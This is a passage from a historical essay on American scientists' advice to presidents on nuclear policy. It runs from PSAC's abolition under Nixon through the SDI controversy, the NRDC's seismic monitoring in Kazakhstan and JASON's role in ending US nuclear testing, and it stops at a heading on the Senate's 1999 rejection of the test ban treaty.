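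*Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons, 1975), a memorandum for President Ford's staff, concluded that PSAC's part in this defeat damaged the advisory system more than anything else. Simmons wrote that scientists had spoken out in a way "calculated to drive a President up the wall". Garwin thinks his report may have contributed to the committee's end.

PSAC held its last meeting in the autumn of 1972, after Nixon's re-election, and had planned to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Stever (2002) remembers arriving late and meeting the physicist Luis Alvarez, who was leaving. "We've been fired," Alvarez told him. On 26 January 1973 Nixon announced that he was also abolishing the White House science office. Its work on military matters went to the Defense Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy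 and defence staff. Congress had sixty days to object but did not.

Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation and inherited the science adviser's job, considers it simplistic to blame the missile defence dispute for the end of PSAC. Under Eisenhower, PSAC and the science adviser had been almost the only people in the White House working on national security. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy then built up the National Security Council's staff, which took over much of that work. PSAC's agenda meanwhile spread to food, pollution and energy, where its members had less experience and the answers depended more on politics. Simmons adds that the later members knew one another less well than the early ones, who had been acquainted since the war.

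Nixon wanted to be rid of PSAC because of its members' dissent, and he could do without it for the reasons Stever gives. The timing fits both explanations. Nixon left PSAC alone for three years after the Safeguard vote, and when he abolished the science office he also abolished two unrelated White House bodies, which suggests a general clear-out. Yet he refused to set up anything similar at Stever's foundation, and Stever recalls that the White House could not bear to hear the committee's name. If Nixon had still relied on PSAC, he would probably have put up with a good deal of criticism from its members.

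Most of the prominent witnesses against Safeguard in 1969 were former advisers. PSAC's serving members had largely kept quiet, as the administration asked, but Nixon later abolished the committee.

### Confidential advice and public dissent

Presidents want advice that they can reject without embarrassment, and they soon stop consulting people who might publish it. But they can also ignore confidential advice without consequence, as Johnson did in 1967. Public dissent is much harder to ignore, though the dissenter may never be consulted again. A further difficulty, as Mervis points out in *Mr. President, What About...?*, is that an adviser's authority ultimately comes from the public's respect for scientific expertise.

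One argument for loyalty is that voters elect the president, not the physicists. Frank Press, who advised President Carter, recalled in Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* that Carter sometimes accepted his technical evaluation but decided otherwise for political reasons, which Press thought reasonable. An adviser who publicly opposes the president may also lose influence over later decisions and be replaced by someone more compliant. Eugene Skolnikoff and Harvey Brooks, who had both worked in the advisory system, argued in *Science* in 1975 that an adviser should forcefully warn the president about the political consequences of a bad policy before the president commits to it. PSAC's greatest success, the 1958 halt in nuclear testing, came from confidential advice to a president who wanted to hear it.

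After the missile-defence debate, the Operations Research Society of America published guidelines in its journal telling analysts to report their results only to the organisation that had paid for them, unless it authorised them to share the results more widely. The same issue reproduced a Senate report on scientists' conflicting testimony.

Primack and von Hippel wrote *Advice and Dissent* to answer such arguments. The book grew out of the student protests of the late 1960s at Stanford, according to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021). People often compared a science adviser to a lawyer with a client. Primack and von Hippel replied that this would make the public the government's opponent in a case where the government had hired nearly all the lawyers. They argued that an election every four years was too weak a check on a president who could keep the relevant facts secret.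 They also thought advisers who stayed quiet to preserve their influence overestimated what they would achieve with it later, and kept waiting until nobody wanted their advice.

Their most painful example concerned Vietnam. In 1966 scientists from the advisory group JASON reported in secret that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective and proposed an electronic barrier instead. The military adopted part of the barrier plan and kept bombing. "I was a dupe," one of the study's leaders told the authors after he had resigned from all his advisory posts.

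Primack and von Hippel proposed that advisers should alert the public to government policies that may threaten its health and welfare, and should speak out when officials mislead a public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. In their case studies, only Bethe and Garwin had made their concerns public on their own initiative. The other advisers contradicted officials only when the officials had misquoted them by name.

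The second rule is easier to defend, because it leaves the decision with the president and requires only that he describe the advice he received honestly. Panofsky, Drell and Goldberger could correct the record without campaigning against anyone. The first rule depends on the adviser's judgment of what threatens the public. Teller sincerely believed that the test ban threatened the public, so an official who accepted the first rule would also have had to accept his campaign against the ban.

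Individual dissenters suffered less than the loyalists feared. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 partly over advice he had given in confidence, whereas Garwin publicly attacked two government projects and was still briefing Kissinger on spy satellites in August 1971. The dissent did more harm to PSAC, whose end left the presidents after Nixon without a source of advice independent of the Pentagon.

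Garwin had a similar experience thirty years later. He was chairing the State Department's advisory board on arms control when George W. Bush became president in 2001, and by his account the new administration dismissed the whole board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* lists this as a case of political interference in science, but gives no evidence that the members' opinions were the reason. New administrations often replace their predecessors' advisers, but the State Department did not appoint a new board until 2005, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in the meantime.

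## Scientists outside government in the 1980s

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". PSAC, which could have advised against the idea, no longer existed. The speech led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Most people called it Star Wars, because its designers hoped to destroy Soviet missiles from space with lasers and particle beams.

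### The advice behind Reagan's speech

Edward Teller was the plan's best-known scientific supporter. Reagan had visited him at the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018), and both men opposed the ABM Treaty. Teller wanted at least a decade of research, including work at Livermore on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Scramble* (1985) describes years of lobbying by Teller and by Daniel Graham, a retired general who preferred non-nuclear weapons based on existing technology. It also reports that Reagan avoided the normal channels for a new defence programme because he expected the government's experts to reject it.

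Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* gives officials more of the credit. When Teller met Reagan on 14 September 1982, the national security adviser, William Clark, asked sceptical questions that weakened Teller's presentation. Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, later took up the idea because the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals was gaining support in Congress, and he thought a defensive programme would be popular and might be useful in arms talks. On 11 February 1983 Admiral James Watkins told Reagan that defensive technology was promising enough to justify a major research effort, and none of the other Joint Chiefs dissented. Reagan already disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, which he compared to two men pointing cocked pistols at each other. Teller had probably helped persuade him that there was an alternative, but the Joint Chiefs' support gave him the occasion to act.

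Reagan's science adviser, the physicist George Keyworth, learned of the plan five days before the speech. Accounts conflict on what his own experts had said. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported that a task force Keyworth had appointed, with Teller as a member, told Reagan the idea seemed technically feasible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* calls his panel's recommendations lukewarm. Keyworth defended the programme anyway. In a 1983 speech quoted in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), he argued that the research could encourage arms reductions long before anyone deployed a system.

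### Carter's study for Congress

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote that study for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. He had full access to secret information but found he could describe the subject adequately without it. The proposed weapons relied on well-known physics, and most existed only on paper. Officials therefore could not easily claim that secret evidence would change critics' minds.

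Carter concentrated on the boost phase, the few minutes when a missile's engines are burning. A missile is easy to detect then because of its heat, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The American MX burned for three minutes and the large Soviet SS-18 for five, but an attacker can shorten the boost phase. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile about the size of the MX could burn out in less than a minute, at an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried a quarter less payload.

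Carter considered the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. SDI's chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, agreed on this, telling the Los Angeles Times that nobody believed in a "100% leak-proof defense". Carter left open whether a partial defence would be worth building, because that depended on its purpose and he could find no clear statement of the programme's goal.

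The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had paid for Graham's project, attacked the agency that published the study. The foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* suggested that the agency might have compromised national security, and reported that Senator Orrin Hatch had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the agency's operations.

### The research boycott

In 1985 the SDI office began offering research money to universities. Gronlund quotes the office as explaining that it was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that work by someone at MIT would give it "something real to sell". MIT's president objected that the office was trying to use his university as a political instrument, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.

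That May, Gronlund and David Wright, a graduate student and a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, started a campaign against SDI grants. It later merged with a similar effort at the University of Illinois. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. If officials meant to present each grant as an endorsement, a physicist could withhold that endorsement by refusing the money.

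The pledge was for university scientists. People at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, and for some of them signing might have meant promising to resign. About a dozen scientists therefore sponsored a separate letter in which laboratory staff could ask Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. An SDI official replied that few engineers had signed and that very little of the programme's work was basic research. If he was right about the research, many of the physicists who signed were giving up money they would not have sought anyway.

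A petition also can't show what non-signers think. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body. Respondents thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. The boycott therefore reflected physicists' views on the programme's aims better than their views on the research it would have stopped.

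Some scientists who shared the signatories' worries disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, who had presented the case against missile defence to Soviet scientists at Pugwash in 1964, was still deeply concerned about SDI, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. The physicist Arno Penzias refused to sign a separate statement against SDI, saying it would be dishonest to use his credentials to judge a programme he had not studied. About 90 scientists, including a former director of Los Alamos, joined a group that supported the programme.

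SDI had enough researchers despite the boycott. By September 1985 its office had about 1,000 proposals from universities. The campaign mattered mainly as publicity, which made it hard for officials to claim that the scientific community supported them.

### The American Physical Society's study

The APS had authorised its own study of laser and particle-beam weapons in November 1983. Its chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Several of the other members worked at military or weapons laboratories, and one taught at the US Military Academy, so SDI's supporters could not plausibly call them peace campaigners. Keyworth had offered to help find government money, but the APS instead funded the study with $200,000 each from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation.

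The members had access to secret information, so their report went through a long security review. They submitted a draft of more than 800 pages in September 1986, and in December the SDI office told them it considered roughly half the draft classified. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* describes months of rewriting and negotiation before the release on 23 April 1987. The reviewers mostly deleted material on how an attacker could defeat a defence.

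In the executive summary of *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis compare the lasers of the time with those a missile defence would need.

| Type of laser | Achieved by 1987 | Needed for missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times more |
| Atomic iodine | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times more |
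| Excimer (ultraviolet pulses) | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 100 megajoules a pulse, or 10,000 times more |
| Free-electron, at a wavelength of one micrometre | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Peak power 100,000 to 1,000,000 times higher |

The group also estimated that just keeping the space stations running might require a hundred or more nuclear reactors in orbit. Soviet missiles could release half a million warheads and decoys, so a defence that stopped 80 per cent of the missiles during the boost phase would still face 100,000 objects. The atmosphere would stop X-ray lasers from working below about 80 kilometres and neutral particle beams below about 120. The fast-burning missile in Carter's study would therefore burn out too low for particle beams to reach and barely high enough for Teller's X-ray laser.

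Bloembergen and colleagues said that nobody yet had enough information to decide whether SDI would work, and that getting it would take a decade or more of intensive research even in the best circumstances. Gronlund later wrote that they had concluded SDI was unworkable, but they had not. According to Physics Today, Patel told reporters that the group had not said whether SDI would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means". The study also left out costs, software and the rocket-powered interceptors that the SDI office had begun to emphasise while it was under way.

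Supporters of SDI thought the APS study's estimate of a decade was too pessimistic. Los Alamos published a 70-page paper by one of its physicists, Gregory Canavan, who debated the study with its chairmen in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* argued that particle-beam research had gone much better than expected and that research on other technologies might too, but conceded that the study was "basically good physics".

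### What the critics changed

Congress was already cutting SDI before the APS study appeared. According to Physics Today's *SDI*, it granted 81 per cent of the administration's request for 1985, 78 per cent for 1986 and 65 per cent for 1987. In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, complained in a letter that "budget growth in SDI has outpaced the progress in technology". The critics had made much the same argument, though the senators also worried about the cost.

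These percentages overstate how much the critics reduced the programme. Before Reagan's speech, the government had planned to request about $2.5 billion for missile defence in 1987. Congress gave SDI $3.5 billion that year, more than twice its 1985 budget. The scientists helped slow the programme's growth, but it was still much larger than the one Reagan had inherited.

Technical problems also did much to slow SDI, and would have slowed it even if every physicist in the country had supported it. By January 1987 SDI's managers had shelved space-based lasers and lost enthusiasm for the X-ray laser. Officials had told senators that putting the system into orbit might take 2,000 space shuttle launches. NASA hoped to reach a maximum of 16 launches a year, and at that rate the work would have taken 125 years.

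The outside critics were more useful on countermeasures because Paul Nitze, by then one of Reagan's arms control advisers, had set a test they could use. A defence had to survive attack and cost less to maintain than the Soviet Union would spend on overwhelming it. Richard Garwin and others argued with officials on those terms for years, but they did not persuade Reagan. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he turned down Gorbachev's offer of drastic nuclear cuts because it would have confined SDI to the laboratory.

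President Clinton cancelled SDI in 1993, and Gronlund credits the experts' opposition. By then the Soviet Union, whose attack SDI was supposed to stop, no longer existed. The editors of an excerpt from Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983) put spending at more than $60 billion by the end of the century, without an operable system. The critics more plausibly helped keep SDI from getting beyond research and development, which left the ABM Treaty in place until 2002. High costs and immature technology also held SDI back, and the sources do not show how much each of the three contributed.

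### How the seismic stations came about

The other campaign began after Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. He hoped the United States would join him, but Reagan refused. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Gorbachev on arms control, looked for a way to keep the idea of a joint halt alive. That October, at a celebration of Niels Bohr's centenary in Copenhagen, he suggested to von Hippel that an outside group might verify that Soviet testing had stopped.

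Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was interested and had his chairman's support. Aaron Tovish, who worked for an international association of legislators, found the seismologist Charles Archambeau, who recruited a field team from the University of California, San Diego.

Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, described presenting the plan at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Within six days Velikhov had his government's approval, and the two organisations signed an agreement to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The American team reached Moscow early in July and had the first station working at Karkaralinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. By the end of August there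 were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk.

### What the stations measured

The stations did not record any Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union conducted none until 26 February 1987, when it ended its moratorium, and after that it insisted on switching off the stations whenever it tested. A military official flew in a few days before each test to seal the instruments, and delays in restarting them kept the stations out of action for about half the time that spring. Cochran did not think this ruined the project, whose main purpose was to show that seismologists could detect secret tests. The shutdowns also gave a private American group advance notice of the tests that the Soviet government announced.

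While running, the stations recorded earthquakes, industrial blasts, American tests in Nevada and background ground vibrations. Archambeau and two colleagues had calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could detect violations of a ban on explosions above one kiloton, even if the violator muffled the explosions in a cavity. They assumed that high-frequency waves travelled well through the region's old, stable rock and that seismologists could find quiet enough sites. Early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with both assumptions.

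The stations also helped with a dispute over whether the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, as the Reagan administration said it probably had. Seismologists estimate yield from the size of the waves that reach distant instruments. The rock deep beneath Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock beneath the Kazakh test site does, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger from far away than an American one of the same yield. American officials had corrected too little for this difference.

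The new stations made it possible to measure the correction. A wave travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan weakens by the same amount as one going the other way. The American government knew the yields of its own tests, so its experts could use the Kazakh recordings of those tests to calculate how much the waves weakened, then adjust the Nevada recordings of Soviet tests. Cochran's preliminary results suggested that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

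The American half of the project went less well. The Reagan administration would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring yields. Velikhov's colleagues suspected a publicity exercise and refused, and the administration limited their visas to seven days. Working in California, the two teams chose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

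### The effect on Congress

Opponents of a test ban had argued for decades that the Soviet Union would never allow adequate monitoring on its territory. Khrushchev's limit of three inspections a year had helped defeat a complete ban in 1963. Now American scientists were operating instruments in Kazakhstan with Soviet permission and without a treaty. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) recalls that Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram in the House. That summer the House voted for the United States to join the Soviet moratorium.

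The vote did not stop American testing, but it shows how the argument had changed. Members of Congress could now ask how many stations a treaty would need and how small an explosion those stations could detect. The Office of Technology Assessment studied these questions in 1988, including how much stations inside the monitored country would improve detection. Congress imposed a testing moratorium in 1992 under pressure that von Hippel attributes partly to the excitement over Kazakhstan.

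Cochran thought the administration was using the older treaty to distract Congress. Officials insisted that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit, which let them argue that the limit needed better verification before anyone considered a complete ban.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments disagreed about how to check the limit. The Soviet Union wanted to use distant seismometers. The United States wanted CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb and measure the speed of the shock wave. Soviet experts objected that CORRTEX could be wrong by a factor of two or more if the country being inspected gave false information about the rock or the position of the bomb.

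In February 1987 Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow on both methods. He invited experts from Los Alamos and Livermore, but they did not come. Velikhov, Cochran, von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev later proposed, according to Gronlund, that each country explode a bomb while teams from both countries measured it by both methods. The governments did this in 1988 and called it the Joint Verification Experiment. It showed that seismic measurement worked. In 1990 they ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, with seismic monitoring and, in certain circumstances, the American method.

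Gronlund writes that it is "not an overstatement" to say that a few scientists were responsible for the ratification. The scientists do have a strong claim to credit for the seismic half of the result, because they had shown that Soviet officials would accept foreign instruments, and their stations had provided the data to answer the charge of cheating. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, also conclude that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot.

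The claim leaves out what the governments wanted. Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to Nevada in 1986 to see CORRTEX demonstrated on a nuclear test, so the experiment gave his officials something they had been requesting for two years. The treaty then allowed the close-range measurements that Soviet officials had resisted. Only Gorbachev could make that concession, and he was making many others at the time. The scientists also had a good deal of help. Tovish wrote in a comment on von Hippel's history that "there were many of us" pushing for a test ban.

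The scientists also had not set out to save the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Cochran's stated aim was to remove verification as an obstacle to a complete ban, but the treaty, ratified in 1990, let both countries keep testing below 150 kilotons. If his early data were right, the Soviet Union was already obeying that limit. By helping to settle the dispute over verification, his side had removed one of the best excuses he accused the administration of using to avoid a ban.

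### Criticism and demonstration

The seismologists had an easier claim to refute than SDI's critics did. A working station in Kazakhstan disproved the claim that the Soviet Union would never allow one. SDI's supporters could still say, after any laser failed, that a better one might work in ten years. They treated each problem the critics raised as a subject for more research, and could even use the APS study as a list of work to fund.

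Members of Congress could also understand what the stations meant without knowing any physics. To follow the case against SDI, they had to judge claims about laser power and Soviet countermeasures while eminent physicists disagreed in public.

Critics can work without anyone's permission. Nobody could stop Garwin from writing about decoys, for example. Cochran's team, by contrast, worked outside the US government but relied on inside access in Moscow through Velikhov, who could get an answer from the Soviet government in six days. Soviet officers could switch off the team's instruments, and American officials could refuse the visas. The APS group was in between, since it wanted secret information and had to negotiate what it could publish.

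The demonstration also proved less than its supporters wanted. Three stations around a known test site could not show that a network would detect a small, muffled explosion elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Seismic monitoring also could not address the other objection to a complete ban, that the United States needed to keep testing to be sure its own warheads would work.

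## JASON and the end of American nuclear testing

Seismologists could tell Congress whether the Soviet Union was testing, but not whether American warheads would still work after decades without tests. Only someone who had seen the secret designs and test results could judge that, and most such people worked for the weapons laboratories, which wanted to keep testing. JASON's members could see them too, but most worked at universities.

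### How JASON works

JASON began in 1960, when a group of mostly young physicists arranged to spend part of each summer on defence problems. Most of the work still happens in summer, when professors are free from teaching. A Pentagon notice of May 2026, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, lists the membership as about 70 and calls for at least four meetings a year.

Government agencies choose the questions JASON studies and pay for the work. Under a 2021 Pentagon contract, any agency could order a full study or a shorter "letter" study. Subjects have ranged from satellites to the ageing of plutonium. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government, books travel, manages security clearances and provides secure rooms. HigherGov lists MITRE's support order for the year from March 2026 as worth up to $7 million.

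A sponsor chooses the question JASON studies but not the members who answer it, and because those members have salaries elsewhere, they are free to give an answer the sponsor dislikes. But JASON usually doesn't start a study until a sponsor asks for one, and the sponsor can keep the answer secret.

### What happened in Vietnam

JASON's work on Vietnam shows how little control advisers have over the use of their ideas. In 1966 its members proposed an electronic barrier as a substitute for bombing. Aircraft would scatter microphones and seismic sensors along the routes that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies south. The military built part of the barrier in Laos, but used the sensors' signals to help direct air strikes.

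JASON members' own alarm prompted a second study. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, published by the government watchdog POGO, reports that war games in 1967 had suggested that nuclear weapons might help South Vietnam. A JASON member also heard a top-ranking officer suggest that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Four members, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, then wrote a secret report on what would follow if the United States used small nuclear weapons there. Leaving morality aside, they found that enemy troops moving through forest in small groups offered few worthwhile targets, while American forces were crowded into ports and large bases and would suffer far more if the Soviet Union or China supplied the other side with similar weapons. Nobody knows whether the report influenced a decision, since there may have been no serious plan to stop.

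In 1971 newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war, which revealed JASON's part in the barrier. The following year protesters occupied a physics building at Columbia University, where several members taught, and protesters in Paris forced Murray Gell-Mann to abandon a lecture. The report against using nuclear weapons stayed secret for another three decades, so the members could not cite it in their defence.

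### The law of 1992

Pressure for a complete test ban had grown since the Soviet Union paused testing in 1985 and American seismic stations were set up in Kazakhstan. In February 1989 an underground test at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive gas, and public anger in Kazakhstan led to the site's closure. Gorbachev announced a new moratorium in October 1991, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin extended it and asked the United States to stop testing too.

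*The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes Congress's response, an amendment by Senators George Mitchell and James Exon, both Democrats, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, that suspended American tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 more tests before 30 September 1996, three of which Britain could share. After that date the United States could not test unless another country did. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill very reluctantly in October 1992.

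The conditions on the 15 tests mattered more than the number. The laboratories could run a safety test only to try out a specific new safety feature in an existing warhead, and a reliability test only if the president certified to Congress that testing that weapon was vital to national security. They could not use any of the tests for general research or new designs.

### Hazel O'Leary's review

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's new energy secretary, to approve the full 15 tests, six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. O'Leary was a lawyer and former electricity executive with no background in nuclear weapons. She astonished her staff by saying she needed to learn more before she signed.

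At the meeting that followed, the laboratories' directors and their weapons chiefs faced four outsiders. One was von Hippel, who received a security clearance just for it. He knew little about warhead design, so he had suggested inviting Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert who had written reports for Congress rebutting the laboratories' case for testing. The others were Sidney Drell, the physicist who had contradicted the Pentagon over missile defence in 1970, and James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense.

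Von Hippel and Kidder compared the proposed tests with the law. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a chemical explosive less likely to go off in a crash, for use in submarine missile warheads. The Navy had already refused it because it could make the warheads larger and heavier. The laboratories also seemed to have no specific doubts about any weapon's reliability.

Drell and Schlesinger were thinking about politics. Drell thought the government had to allow the tests so that the laboratories' directors would support a test ban treaty when it reached the Senate. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test its warhead and thought the Americans might as well test too. (A hole 1,600 feet deep was waiting in Nevada for a joint test with Britain, and it is now a tourist attraction.)

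As von Hippel remembers it, Al Narath, the director of the Sandia laboratory, then told O'Leary in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. Von Hippel was recalling the conversation 26 years later, and he had been on one side of the argument. But he saw evidence for this account after he joined the White House science office that September. A National Security Council official was making the budget office give the Energy Department's weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, and the laboratories had wide freedom in how they spent it.

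O'Leary still had to persuade Clinton, and the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed her. Clinton sided with her. On 3 July 1993 he announced that American weapons were safe and reliable and that the harm further tests would do to nonproliferation efforts outweighed their benefits. He also said he would order preparations to resume testing if another country tested.

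Von Hippel learned from satellite evidence that China was about to test. He wrote the president's science adviser what he calls a passionate memo against carrying out the threat to resume American testing. He also emailed the head of China's weapons laboratory, whom he knew from arms control conferences, through an intermediary. China tested anyway on 5 October, but the United States did not resume testing.

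### Stockpile stewardship

The laboratories' money paid for stockpile stewardship, a programme to keep old warheads working without exploding them. Engineers take weapons apart to look for signs of ageing and replace worn components. Physicists compare computer simulations with records of past tests and with experiments in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a chain reaction.

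Each laboratory director named the investments he considered essential if he was to support a treaty. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion building in which 192 lasers compress pellets of fusion fuel. Its main goal was a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target, and it did not achieve this until December 2022. Von Hippel thinks the computers were a better investment. He also points out that by 2019 the weapons budget was well above its Cold War level, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 per cent. He blames this partly on stewardship and partly on poor management at the agency in charge.

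The laboratories had argued that American warheads could not be maintained without tests because their designers had pared them down so far to save weight. They wanted to design replacements with more margin for error. By 2008 most people in the nuclear weapons establishment had concluded that the existing designs were good enough. JASON agreed in a 2009 study, which *JASON LEP Study* (Lewis, 2009) published early. The study found "no evidence" that ageing or refurbishment had made the deployed warheads harder to certify, but warned that the programme could lose its experts if they thought the work was unimportant.

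### The report of August 1995

Clinton's 1993 decision left open what a permanent treaty would forbid. Pentagon officials wanted it to allow small explosions, and the limit under discussion was the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Energy Department asked JASON whether such tests would help keep the stockpile reliable.

Drell chaired the study. His 13 co-authors included Garwin and Dyson; John Richter and John Kammerdiener, who had designed warheads at Los Alamos; Seymour Sack, who had designed them at Livermore; and Robert Peurifoy, a former vice president of Sandia. The group's weapons experience made it hard for officials who disliked the conclusions to dismiss them as the opinion of professors who had never built a bomb.

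Most modern American warheads explode in two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell and start fission. The fission ignites a small amount of fusion fuel, called boost gas, inside the shell. If the boost gas does not burn properly, the primary may be too weak to ignite the second stage, which supplies most of the energy. Designers therefore watch the primary's performance margin, the difference between the lowest yield they expect from it and the lowest yield that would still set off the second stage.

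In *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), the public summary of the study, they considered tests of several sizes.

| Yield | What a test could show | JASON's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT | Whether a warhead stays safe if its explosive goes off at one point | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Parts of the fission process before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
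| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn | Useful only if the tests continue indefinitely |
| Above about 10,000 tons | Whether the whole primary works and ignites the second stage | Possibly necessary after a grave, unforeseen fault |

The 500-ton test was the serious candidate. Its supporters reasoned that if a small test showed the boost gas starting to burn, designers could extrapolate to the full yield of an identical primary. If engineers had to replace an aged component twenty years later with one made by a different process, they could test the rebuilt primary at 500 tons and gain some confidence that it still worked.

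Drell and colleagues accepted this argument and concluded that the United States would benefit only if it went on testing for as long as it kept the weapons. The tests were meant to check changes to the weapons, and the changes that mattered were many years away. A few tests in the 1990s would improve the theory and the computer codes, but could not show whether a component manufactured in 2015 was good enough. Continued testing would turn a comprehensive ban into another threshold treaty like the one of 1974, with a lower limit.

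They also ranked the small tests below the stewardship programme and below widening the margins directly, for example by adjusting the amount of boost gas in a warhead or refilling it more often. Small tests would not help much in the worst case, because proving the repair of a serious fault in an existing design might take an explosion of more than 10 kilotons, at least twenty times the proposed limit. For that emergency they relied on a standard clause that lets a country leave a treaty when its "supreme national interest" requires it. They concluded that the United States could sign a ban of unlimited duration if it included that clause.

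The study relied on two decades of evidence from about 150 tests of modern warheads. It also assumed that the United States would keep to its 1992 decision not to develop new designs, so someone who wanted new warheads could accept all of the study's physics and still want to test. Drell and colleagues said they had not studied in detail how anyone would monitor a ban on very small explosions.

The report is dated 3 August 1995, and officials cleared its summary for publication the next day. On 11 August Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size, which negotiators called a "zero-yield" ban.

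### Two accounts of the decision

Gronlund credits JASON's report with a large effect on American policy. The timing fits her view, since the announcement came eight days after the report. The support of experienced weapons designers also fits it, because it gave Clinton an answer to the Pentagon that the treaty's usual supporters could not have given him.

Von Hippel's history of the decision to stop testing does not mention the report. In his account, Congress forced a decision in 1992, O'Leary rejected the laboratories' case for testing in 1993, and the laboratories agreed to give up tests in return for a guaranteed budget. He was present when O'Leary made her decision and naturally remembers it well. But he gives much of the credit to people other than scientists, including Kazakh protesters and the Russian and American leaders.

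The two accounts are partly about different decisions. By August 1995 the United States had not tested for almost three years, the law was about to forbid most further tests, and the laboratories had their funding. JASON cannot have caused any of that. The remaining question was whether the permanent ban would allow small explosions. Von Hippel's account doesn't settle that question, which JASON addressed directly.

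Clinton might have chosen zero yield anyway. He had already overruled the Pentagon once, and a treaty allowing tests of up to 500 tons would have been hard to defend to countries without nuclear weapons, whose support he needed that year to extend the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty indefinitely. They agreed to the extension in May. JASON's most likely contribution was to make the choice safer for him, much as Bethe's panel had for Eisenhower in 1958. Without the report, the Pentagon could have kept claiming that the warheads needed small tests, and Clinton would have had to choose between accepting that claim and getting the treaty he wanted.

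Drell was involved at both stages. In 1993 he favoured letting the laboratories test because he thought the treaty would need their directors' support in the Senate. His concern about the Senate was justified, as it rejected the treaty in 1999.

### The Senate's rejection

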